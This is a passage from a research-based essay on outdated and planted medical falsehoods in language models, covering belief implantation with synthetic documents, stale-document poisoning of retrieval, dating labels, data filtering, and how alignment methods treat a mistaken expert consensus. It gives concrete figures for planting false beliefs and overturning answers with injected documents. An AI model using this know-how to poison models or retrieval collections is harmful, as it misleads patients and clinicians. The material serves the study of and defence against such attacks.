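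Training on many documents worked much better. For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with it, and mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Most of the resulting beliefs carried over to related tasks and survived four rounds of argument with a second model. The main exceptions were beliefs that contradict basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

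A developer could use the same method to teach a correction. A belief typically took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and generating all 40,000 cost about $80. Using many kinds of document made the model better at applying the fact in its reasoning. Attributing the documents to prestigious institutions made no clear difference. For the kidney equation, the documents would have to cover the new formula, the failed muscle explanation and the consequences for patients near a threshold.

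The experiments planted falsehoods, so they do not show how well a true correction would displace a mistaken belief that appears thousands of times in a model's training data. The developer would also need to test more than the model's direct answers, since Tian and Rizoiu found that a corrected model can still make wrong decisions.

### Old and new guidance side by side

Training can also contrast the outdated answer with the current one. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the layout of these comparisons matters.

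The researchers took current recommendations from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American group of cancer centres, and asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, whether each one was correct. When the model judged a recommendation incorrect, they asked for its preferred alternative and an explanation of the clinical difference. Each training item was based on a current recommendation, one or more wrong alternatives from the model, and the contrast between them. The alternatives represented outdated or mistaken information in the model and did not have to come from an earlier guideline.

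Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned this material into four kinds of exam question, all based on the same 2,530 patient descriptions:

- A short-answer question describes one patient and asks for the current recommendation, with reasons for rejecting the alternatives.
- A multiple-select question gives one patient a list of options, of which more than one may be right.
- A fill-in-the-blank question removes the updated term from a patient's story.
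- An extended matching question presents several related patients with one shared list of options, and the model must match each patient to the right one.

In the last format, the right option for one patient can be wrong for the next. A similar set on kidney function might describe an American laboratory in 2015, the same laboratory today, and a European laboratory that follows its federation's advice. The shared options would be the 2009 equation with its race coefficient, the 2009 equation without it, and the 2021 equation.

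Clinical reviewers checked a tenth of the questions after each round of writing, and 94.8% of those in the final check passed. Huang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each format, with the same amount of training for each. They tested how well the copies could work out the stage of the cancer in 1,992 cases from an American cancer registry. They also used HealthBench Professional, a benchmark based on clinicians' real conversations with chatbots, to see whether the training had damaged the model's general medical ability.

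| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasons | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Fact editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
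| Fact editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Extended matching raised the number of correctly staged cases by about 143, only about 42 more than the short-answer format did. Its advantage was larger when the reasons also had to be right. It was also the best format for Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. RECIPE, an editing method, did nearly as well on cancer stages but cut the general score by more than half.

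Huang and colleagues think extended matching works because it includes more clinical distinctions in each example. It also changed the model's internal representations less than the other formats did. They describe this evidence as diagnostic, not as proof of the cause.

All four formats in the study included the rejected alternatives alongside current recommendations, so no copy of the model trained on current recommendations alone. The results therefore support a particular way of contrasting the two, but they do not show that including the superseded advice helped.

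Correcting a model can lower its score on an outdated benchmark. In one older benchmark, only 43.8% of the questions about a common lung cancer still agree with current guidelines. The original model scored 32.7% on the lung cancer questions, and the copy trained on extended matching scored 23.2%. On the liver cancer questions, 92.2% of which are still current, the original scored 63.1% and the copy scored 82.1%.

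### Retrieving current guidance

In *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt, leaving the model unchanged. If the collection contains the current guideline, this can correct both a planted dose and an old formula, but an outdated document can introduce an error that the model would not have made without it.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured this risk with 317 rules that had been reversed, 87 of them medical. They took only questions that a model had answered correctly without help and added a short outdated recommendation to the prompt. This overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Models followed up-to-date documents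 in 97% to 100% of trials.

The instruction makes the higher figures less surprising, because a model that follows it will repeat whatever the document recommends. But companies also tell their assistants to rely on retrieved text, often to stop them inventing answers. Strong models seem to be vulnerable too. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right. *HoH* (2025) similarly found that retrieving only outdated passages was worse than retrieving nothing relevant.

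Ranking newer documents higher is a defence against superseded advice. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with collections of one current and two outdated documents, and the share of overturned answers fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. But the same rule could help an attacker, because a planted page will often be the newest on its subject. Defending against planted text requires a trusted collection that outsiders cannot add to.

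### Labels for date and status

A model can't tell from a document's date alone whether its advice still applies. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversed rules. They showed models the same old document twice, once with a question dated while the advice was valid and once with a question dated after the advice had been replaced. Changing the question's date had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

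The test offered only two answers, the old one and the new one, so a model that knew the document had expired could pick the new one without knowing anything about the new rule. In an ordinary conversation, the model would have to supply the new rule itself, so the document should ideally name its replacement as well as its end date.

*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) also reports that models use a stated period of validity without being told to, but ignore source names as a sign of reliability even when prompted to consider them. Labeling superseded guidance "valid from 2009 to 2021" is therefore likely to work better than naming the committee.

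These labels are in the prompt, but developers usually leave such labels out of training data. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that models train on text from many sources without information about its origin, so they can distinguish sources mainly by style. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes one way to restore this information. For the first 90% of training, a line giving the web domain comes before each document, and the model learns to predict the document but not the line. The last 10% has no labels, so that the model also works without them.

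In principle, dates could do the same for medical advice. Suppose 950 documents from before 2021 use the race coefficient, and 60 of the 300 written since then still do. Without dates, the contamination fraction for today's question is:

(950 + 60) ÷ 1,250 = 81%

An ideal predictor that learned to separate the two periods would answer questions about the present using only the later documents, of which 20% are wrong. It could still give the old answer to a question about 2015. No one has yet tried this on medical text. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from labelling news with its place of origin, and proposed extending the labels to publication dates.

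Labeling a text as false seems to work less well in training. When Slocum and colleagues marked their synthetic documents as false, the model still came to believe all but the most egregious claims. One likely reason is that training rewards the model for predicting every sentence after the warning, including the false ones, which repetition strengthens.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes a stronger form of label. Developers would devote 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning text to false claims that fact-checkers have examined, mark each one as false and put the correct information beside it. Unlike a warning alone, the correction gives the model something true to learn from the same example. Given Slocum and colleagues' result, developers should check that the model learns the correction and not the false claim.

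### What deletion would lose

Deleting poisoned data usually loses little of value, because nobody needs 250 documents of gibberish or a forged dose. A developer who deletes the fake bixonimania papers can keep the news reports about the hoax, which a chatbot needs to tell a worried patient that the disease does not exist.

An old consensus differs from a planted falsehood because people acted on it and recorded the results. Suppose a hospital record from 2015 gives a Black patient's eGFR as 64, calculated with the 2009 equation. Dividing by the equation's race coefficient, 1.159, gives 55, which is below the threshold of 60 for chronic kidney disease. A model trained without any mention of the coefficient could not detect that it had raised the result above the threshold. The European federation still supports the 2009 equation without the race term, so the equation is not obsolete everywhere.

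Old text also explains why a rule changed. A patient who asks why their kidney result fell in 2022 even though their blood test was the same needs to hear about the old formula. So does a doctor who learned the muscle explanation and wants to know what was wrong with it. Models are already much less accurate on past guidelines than on current ones, and deleting the old text would make this worse.

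Knowing the history of one mistake may help expose another. People accepted the muscle explanation long after there was evidence against it, and a reader who knows this has good reason to ask whether anyone has measured the supposed cause behind other formulas that adjust for race. No experiment here shows that training on this history would teach a language model to raise the same question, but leaving the history out would give the model less to learn from.

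A short, accurate history could serve many of these purposes in place of thousands of old papers. This is a good argument for removing duplicates, but a weaker one for removing the original documents, because the historian may leave out details that a later reader needs, such as who was in the study or which version of an equation a laboratory used. A history written before 2008 would probably have repeated the muscle explanation as fact.

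Fraudulent trials need a mixture of the two approaches. A developer can remove the invented patient data from the DECREASE trials, or mark it as unreliable, and still keep the European guidelines that relied on it. Without those guidelines, a model could not explain why a surgeon prescribed beta blockers in 2010.

### When old text does harm

Keeping old text without labels is dangerous because training does little to filter out consistent errors, as Krestnikov found in small models. In the example of 950 documents that give the muscle explanation and 50 that reject it, keeping only 25 of the most informative old documents would lower the contamination fraction from 95% to 33% while preserving most of the history. Labels and paired corrections could lower the risk further.

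Deletion may be the better choice for a small model with a narrow task. A prescribing assistant that only answers questions about current doses has little need for old guidelines, and in Ahmed and colleagues' test, smaller models made less use of stated end dates. The developer could keep the old text in a separate archive for models that read medical records.

Some old medical writing is also hateful. Cartwright's claims about the lungs of enslaved people are part of the history of spirometry, but few developers would want a model to absorb them as written. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Toxicity of the Commons* with a large collection of public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A filter built for modern web pages did badly on these texts. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters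 and reacted to words such as "army" and "fear". A list of banned words would have removed newspaper items in which "bitch" always meant a female animal.

Arnett and colleagues instead had a language model score passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice about race, sex, religion and disability. An objective mention of a stereotype scores 0, and open promotion of hatred scores 3. They trained a faster classifier on these scores. Their policy is to keep mildly harmful texts with a warning and rewrite the worst ones to make them less harmful.

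Rewriting suits a developer who wants more safe text, but it damages a historical record. A cleaned-up version of Cartwright's text would no longer show what doctors once claimed or how they argued for it. For a medical archive, it would be better to keep the original out of general training and use a dated account that quotes and rebuts it. The scores would also miss most consensus errors. The 2009 kidney equation, for example, expresses no hatred, so a classifier of this kind would be unlikely to flag it.

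Filters can also remove text about the people they are supposed to protect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on web pages that mentioned identifiable people. One widely used word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women but 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. All the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than those of Western men.

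Part of this was intended, since pornographic actors were the largest group among the Western women removed. Filters that compare pages with high-quality text instead removed more mentions of men. They were also poor at finding harmful content. One discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of the sentences other filters had flagged.

These figures are about names rather than medical facts, but a crude filter against racial medicine could easily do similar damage. If it deleted every page that mentioned Black patients and kidney function together, it would remove the old coefficient along with advice that Black patients need, leaving the model with less information about the people the error had harmed.

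### Records, notice and compensation

Correcting a model does not help a patient whom the old advice has already harmed. Hospitals can sometimes correct old records if they kept the data needed to recalculate the results. A laboratory that stored a patient's creatinine, age and sex can recalculate his eGFR. For the 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the result falls from 21.5 to 19.7, just below the transplant threshold. A clinic that stored the litres of air a worker breathed out can apply a new lung equation. But nobody can recalculate an oximeter reading of 93% without an arterial blood test from the same time, so a hospital can only mark such readings as less certain.

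The record should show the corrected figure beside the old one, with the date and formula for each. If the hospital overwrites 21.5 with 19.7, a later doctor will see that the patient qualified for the waiting list but not why earlier doctors didn't refer him. A model trained on the altered record would learn from a decision that no longer fits the recorded evidence. Retractions need similar care, since someone who read only the notice in the bixonimania case couldn't tell which claim was false.

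Notifying people is useful when they can still do something, such as have a test repeated, ask for a referral or apply for a new disability rating. For a consensus error, hospitals can search decades of records for the patients affected. A planted falsehood in a chatbot may have reached fewer people, but a wrong dose is more urgent, and the chatbot's answer may never have entered a medical record. Only the company that runs the chatbot may be able to find those users, if it has kept their conversations. To notify them, it would need a procedure more like a drug recall than a software update.

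Compensation is harder to arrange. Whoever planted a dangerous dose is clearly responsible, but victims may never identify them. The people behind a consensus error are known, but a doctor who followed the accepted guideline can usually defend the decision by the standards of the time. Compensation that requires proof of fault would therefore miss many of the people harmed. The American transplant network avoided this problem when it restored lost waiting time, because an old creatinine result was enough to show that a patient had lost it. A patient sent home after a falsely reassuring oximeter reading may have no comparable evidence.

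## What alignment methods do when the authorities are wrong

*Alignment methods* are techniques developers use to make a model behave as people intend, and most depend on somebody's judgement of which answers are good. Suppose a developer had built a medical chatbot in 2015, when nearly every American kidney specialist would have approved of the race coefficient, and a user had asked it why Black patients get a higher GFR estimate.

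The best answer at the time would have given the 2009 equation, which American laboratories used, and explained that Black volunteers had more creatinine on average at the same measured GFR. It would also have said that a 2008 study of dialysis patients had cast doubt on the usual explanation, greater muscle mass, and that an equation based on cystatin C worked without a race term. Researchers had published all of this by 2015, so a chatbot could have given this answer from existing research.

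### Human ratings

Training on human ratings would probably have suppressed the part about the 2008 study. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the difference between the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, predicts which one raters will prefer:

Pr(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 95% of raters prefer the muscle explanation to an answer that questions it, the gap between the scores is log(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.9. Training also applies a penalty of strength β when the language model moves away from its original behaviour. At the ideal balance between high scores and a low penalty:

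odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)

Suppose the model gave the muscle explanation in 95% of its answers before this training, which is odds of 19 to 1. The odds become 361 to 1 with β = 1, and 6,859 to 1 with β = 0.5. Pretraining tends to copy each view's share of the text, but training on ratings can turn a 95% majority into near unanimity. Direct preference optimisation has the same target odds. In practice, training stops before reaching them and raters also care about clarity and tone, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

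Hiring specialists as raters, the usual remedy for medical mistakes, would not have helped in 2015 and might have made things worse. Lay raters who had never heard of the coefficient might have liked a cautious answer, whereas kidney specialists would have seen that it departed from what they taught. Asking raters to open the cited studies before choosing would have been more useful, because some would then have read the 2008 result.

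*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2024) makes a similar objection about ethics, arguing that human ratings contain the moral blind spots of their time and that models trained on those ratings can pass the blind spots back to users.

### Written principles

A developer can instead write down how a model should treat experts. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should base its confidence on evidence even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy counts as a breach of honesty.

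Anthropic is more conservative about actions. It wants a "strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior" because a model often lacks context, someone may be trying to deceive it, and it can repeat one mistake across many conversations. Under these principles, a chatbot in 2015 could have told a patient that the muscle explanation was doubtful, but it should not have quietly replaced the laboratory's formula with its own.

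The constitution also calls for several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". That provision would not have helped in 2015, because kidney specialists had a consensus. Only the principle of matching confidence to evidence gave a reason to mention the 2008 study.

Whether this principle would have worked depends on how developers apply it. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. If a model ranks the responses, and nearly all the papers it has learned from give the muscle explanation, it may judge a confident answer about muscle to be well supported. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood raises the related concern that a constitution, which comes from a particular group of people, may pass on their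 cultural perspective.

OpenAI's principles originally depended on human raters. Its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of what is now the Model Spec, was meant to guide researchers and data labellers producing training data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A labeller in 2015 could have followed such a document faithfully and still approved the muscle explanation.

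OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can change. By default, the assistant should take an objective point of view, describe significant views fairly and give them attention in proportion to their support. On the kidney question, the 2008 study deserves a few words at most if support means the number of specialists who agree, but much more if it means the quality of the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks how much extra muscle explains the coefficient has assumed without support that muscle explains it, but the model can apply the guidance only if it can identify that premise as unsupported.

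### Supervisors who know less than the model

A model may eventually know more than the people who train it. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a weak model play the part of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes, and measured how far the student surpassed its supervisor:

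share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

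Burns and colleagues warned that future models might find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors. Later theory explains why this matters. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain simplifying assumptions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

The supervisor's error, the student's error and the difference between their answers are all average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 9 and the student's answers differ from the supervisor's by 5, the student's error is at most 4. If the student reproduces the supervisor's answers exactly, its error is also 9.

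Scattered mistakes are hard to reproduce, so the student tends to disagree with them and improve, but a systematic error is easy to learn. A strong model could learn to multiply every Black patient's estimate by 1.159 from a modest number of examples, and the theorem would then not guarantee any improvement. The same is true of a fixed explanation, such as greater muscle mass. Krestnikov's small models showed a similar contrast between random and consistent errors.

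Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers helps only if those answers are right. GPT-4 had learned much about language tasks before it saw the weak supervisor's answers, so it could rely on better knowledge than the supervisor's. But on the kidney question in 2015, both the supervisors and the pretraining text would have favoured the muscle explanation.

### Looking for truth inside the model

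Some researchers try to bypass the supervisor by examining the numbers inside a network as it processes a claim. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers. If a model represents which claims are true, a probe might identify them even when the model's answers repeat a popular mistake.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a signal without telling the probe which claims were true. They presented each claim in two versions, one labelled true and one labelled false. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋, training minimises:

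(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1, as they should. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. On average, the method was somewhat more accurate than asking the models directly.

But the formula rewards consistency, and false answers can also be consistent. For the claim that muscle explains the difference in creatinine, a probe that tracks the evidence could give the claim a probability of 0 and its negation a probability of 1, for a loss of zero. A probe that tracks what specialists believed in 2015 would give the reverse and also have a loss of zero.

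In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that this happens in practice. They proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the formula. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, to the prompts, some probes tracked her opinion instead of the correct answer.

Labelled examples make a better probe possible. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best type of probe, trained on prompts without Bob, recovered 89% of the gap in performance between the truthful and untruthful settings. This is encouraging for cases where a model has learned the right answer but gives a wrong one. However, the training that taught these models the errors also taught them the correct answers.

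When the medical consensus is wrong, the labels used to train a probe can be wrong too. Suppose a developer trains a probe on 1,000 medical claims, and specialists are right about 990 of them. A probe that tracks truth will get only ten more claims right than one that tracks expert belief, and it will score lower if the labels come from specialists. Adding old mistakes that doctors have since corrected helps separate truth from what people used to believe, but not from what experts believe now, because today's experts also know about those mistakes.

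A more demanding test would use a model trained only on text from before a correction. If a probe in a model with a 2007 cutoff, before the dialysis study appeared, rated the muscle explanation as doubtful, that would be evidence that the method finds more than opinion. The test could still fail simply because the model might never have worked out the right answer.

### Models that hold beliefs in place

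Qiu and colleagues want alignment methods to anticipate moral change instead of copying present values. They warn of *value lock-in*, in which AI systems absorb the values of their time, reinforce them in users and so slow moral progress. Their main example of such progress is the abolition of slavery.

To study this, they collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and gave two Llama 3 models further training on each century's writing, which produced 18 historical models. These stand in for the people of each period. An alignment method works through the centuries in order, and each century's model supplies its preferences. Qiu and colleagues describe every model's values as a list of 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions, and set three tasks:

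- In PG-Follow, the method has to keep up with values as they change.
- In PG-Predict, it earns more for matching the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the aligned model also influences the historical one, so the method can speed up or hold back change.

The simplest methods repeat ordinary alignment in each century. Others extend past trends, so if approval of a practice fell from 80% to 60% over one century, a straight-line forecast would put it at 40% after the next. On PG-Predict, the best forecasting method scored 29.5 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, compared with 23.3 for the best method without a forecast. With direct preference optimisation, the method without a forecast was slightly ahead, at 31.7 to 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

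Forecasting would have been a poor way to judge the kidney coefficient. Its use in American laboratories grew between 1999 and 2015, so extending the trend would have predicted even wider acceptance. Evidence and argument reversed the trend, and the record of past approval contained little sign of either.

Another limitation is that the historical models probably retain some modern knowledge, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on anything from the sixteenth century. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values and that the texts lack cultural diversity. A medical version of the benchmark would need models trained from scratch on text up to a chosen year, and questions about medical advice that later changed.

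Qiu, He and colleagues later looked for lock-in among present-day users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then train on what those users write. The researchers simulated this loop with language models and examined records of real conversations with GPT models, where the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after some new versions came out. The drop fits the hypothesis, but the chatbot's users and their reasons for using it may have changed at the same time.

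Such a loop could slow a medical correction. Suppose specialists write half of all new documents on the subject and a model writes the other half. If only 20% of the specialists' documents still give the muscle explanation but 90% of the model's do, the error appears in 55% of new documents (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90%). The next model will then learn from a literature that looks much less settled than the profession is.

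### Three policies for disagreement

Developers still have to decide what a model should do when the evidence seems to contradict the experts. It could defer to the current consensus, follow its own reading of the evidence, or report the consensus, the evidence for it, and any serious dissent.

Deference works well for most medical questions. A chatbot that followed dermatologists would have rejected bixonimania, and one that followed official dosing would ignore a planted dose. Doctors can also predict a deferential chatbot's answers. But it repeats every consensus error for as long as the profession does. In 2010 it would have recommended beta blockers before surgery to anyone who met the European criteria, and it might have reassured a researcher who asked about weaknesses in the evidence.

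A model that relies on its own reading of the evidence could have cast doubt on the muscle explanation years before most textbooks did. But most challenges to a consensus are wrong, so even a discerning model can do harm by accepting them. Suppose 1,000 papers challenge accepted medical claims and 40 are right. A model that accepts 80% of the correct challenges and 5% of the incorrect ones would accept 32 correct challenges and 48 incorrect ones.

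Always deferring would give the right answer in 960 cases, compared with 944 for following the model's reading. To do better than deference, the model would have to accept fewer than 3.3% of the bad challenges (32 ÷ 960). This comparison counts every mistake equally, though a rare correction might matter more than several minor errors. Still, 3.3% is a strict limit, and an attacker will try to make bad challenges convincing.

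An obvious way to disguise a planted claim is to present it as brave dissent. A forged paper can include tables, describe a profession that refuses to listen and present its author as the only person willing to speak. A model trained to value independence may be especially likely to accept such a paper. Whether a claim has been ignored is little help in judging whether it is true, since accurate claims are ignored too. Manufacturers ignored Jubran and Tobin's accurate warning about oximeters for decades.

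Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is a real example of false dissent. It described 12 children and suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. *Fraud Behind the MMR Scare* recounts how the journalist Brian Deer investigated the study's data for the medical journal *BMJ*, which called the study fraudulent in 2011. A careful model in 1998 could have given the paper little weight, because a study of 12 children without a comparison group cannot establish a cause. The model could not have discovered the fraud from the published text, and a larger fraudulent study would have been harder to dismiss.

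Reporting both the consensus and the dissent makes better use of an uncertain judgement. In the example of 1,000 papers, a challenge that the model finds convincing has a 40% chance of being right (32 ÷ 80), up from 4% before the model read it. That is too low to justify replacing the standard advice, but high enough that a doctor would want to know about it. In 2015, reporting both would have come closest to the best answer about the coefficient.

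The worst failure of presenting both sides is false balance. An attacker only has to get a planted claim included as "the other side", and a patient who reads two paragraphs of equal length may conclude that the experts are evenly divided. The model therefore has to state how strong each side's evidence is and leave out challenges that have none. That requires the same judgement that made the second policy risky, although a mistake does less damage when the user can see the competing evidence. The policy is also awkward for a nurse who needs one dose immediately, but the model can give the current dose first and explain the dispute afterwards.

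### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

An official change of position tests all three policies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told readers in *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) that researchers had found no links between vaccine ingredients and autism. The agency replaced this message on 19 November 2025, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). In the new text, it rejects the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not "ruled out" a contribution from infant vaccines. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom Koda describes in a CNN report as a longtime anti-vaccine activist, directed the change. The revised text was still online in September 2026.

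The CDC gives detailed reasons, and its critics have replies to each.

| The CDC's argument | The reply |
|---|---|
| No study shows that the vaccines given in the first year do not cause autism. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine found the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine inadequate to accept or reject a link. | Researchers have not tested every vaccine separately, but a 2013 study of total exposure to vaccine proteins and sugars in the first two years found no link. |
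| Studies of the MMR vaccine are observational, have serious flaws and may miss vulnerable groups of children. | Large studies in several countries, with different methods and populations, agree that there is no link. |
| One analysis in a Danish study found a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium from vaccines. | The study's main result was no increase in risk, and a paper with many secondary analyses will produce some positive results by chance. |
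| Autism diagnoses have risen along with the number of infant vaccines. | Many things rose over the same decades, including awareness of autism and the breadth of its definition. |

The CDC concedes that correlation does not prove causation and that reviews have found strong evidence against a link with the MMR vaccine. It argues that the remaining gaps justify more research and that the old wording was too strong.

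There is a gap in research on individual infant vaccines, but the new wording makes the question look far more open than it is. A study can limit how large a risk might be, but it can't prove that the risk is zero. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was slightly less common after the MMR vaccine, with a risk ratio of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The upper limit corresponds to a 2% increase. About 1% of the children were diagnosed with autism, so a 2% increase would mean about two extra cases per 10,000 children, yet by the CDC's standard the study has not "ruled out" a link.

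The Institute of Medicine's verdict is also weaker support than it appears. The institute examined 158 possible links between vaccines and health problems, and judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject 135 of them. It usually reached this conclusion when there were few good studies, so the verdict doesn't show that it was particularly suspicious of a link to autism.

Most medical authorities have kept their position. The World Health Organization concluded from research published through 2025 that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link between vaccines and autism. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people. National autism and disability organisations called the CDC's new claim false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism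 Page* (2025).

A chatbot that deferred to the CDC would have reversed its answer overnight, although no new study had overturned the old one, and so would a reference check that used the agency's page as its answer key. Deferring to the wider profession would have kept the answer stable, which protects users when one organization departs from the evidence. But it would not have helped with the kidney coefficient, which almost the whole profession accepted.

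A model that weighed the evidence itself would probably side with the World Health Organization, since the large studies are in its training data. The revised page could still mislead a weaker reader because it quotes official reviews, gives page numbers and contends that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. Good dissent has these features too, and this page also has the authority of a government agency.

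Under the third policy, a parent who asked whether vaccines cause autism would first learn that large studies have found no link. The chatbot would then explain that the evidence is strongest for the MMR vaccine and that researchers have done less work on some infant vaccines individually. It would mention that the CDC changed its wording in November 2025, at Kennedy's direction, and that most medical bodies reject the change. Including the CDC's position would make the answer longer, but a parent who had already read the CDC's page could reasonably distrust a chatbot that ignored it.

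The model should also take into account the evidence behind an official change. When the kidney task force changed its advice in 2021, it could point to a refitted equation that researchers had tested against measured GFR. The CDC revised its page mainly by reinterpreting earlier studies, and promised new research on possible biological mechanisms. If that research produces sound measurements, the chatbot's answer should reflect them, whatever they show.
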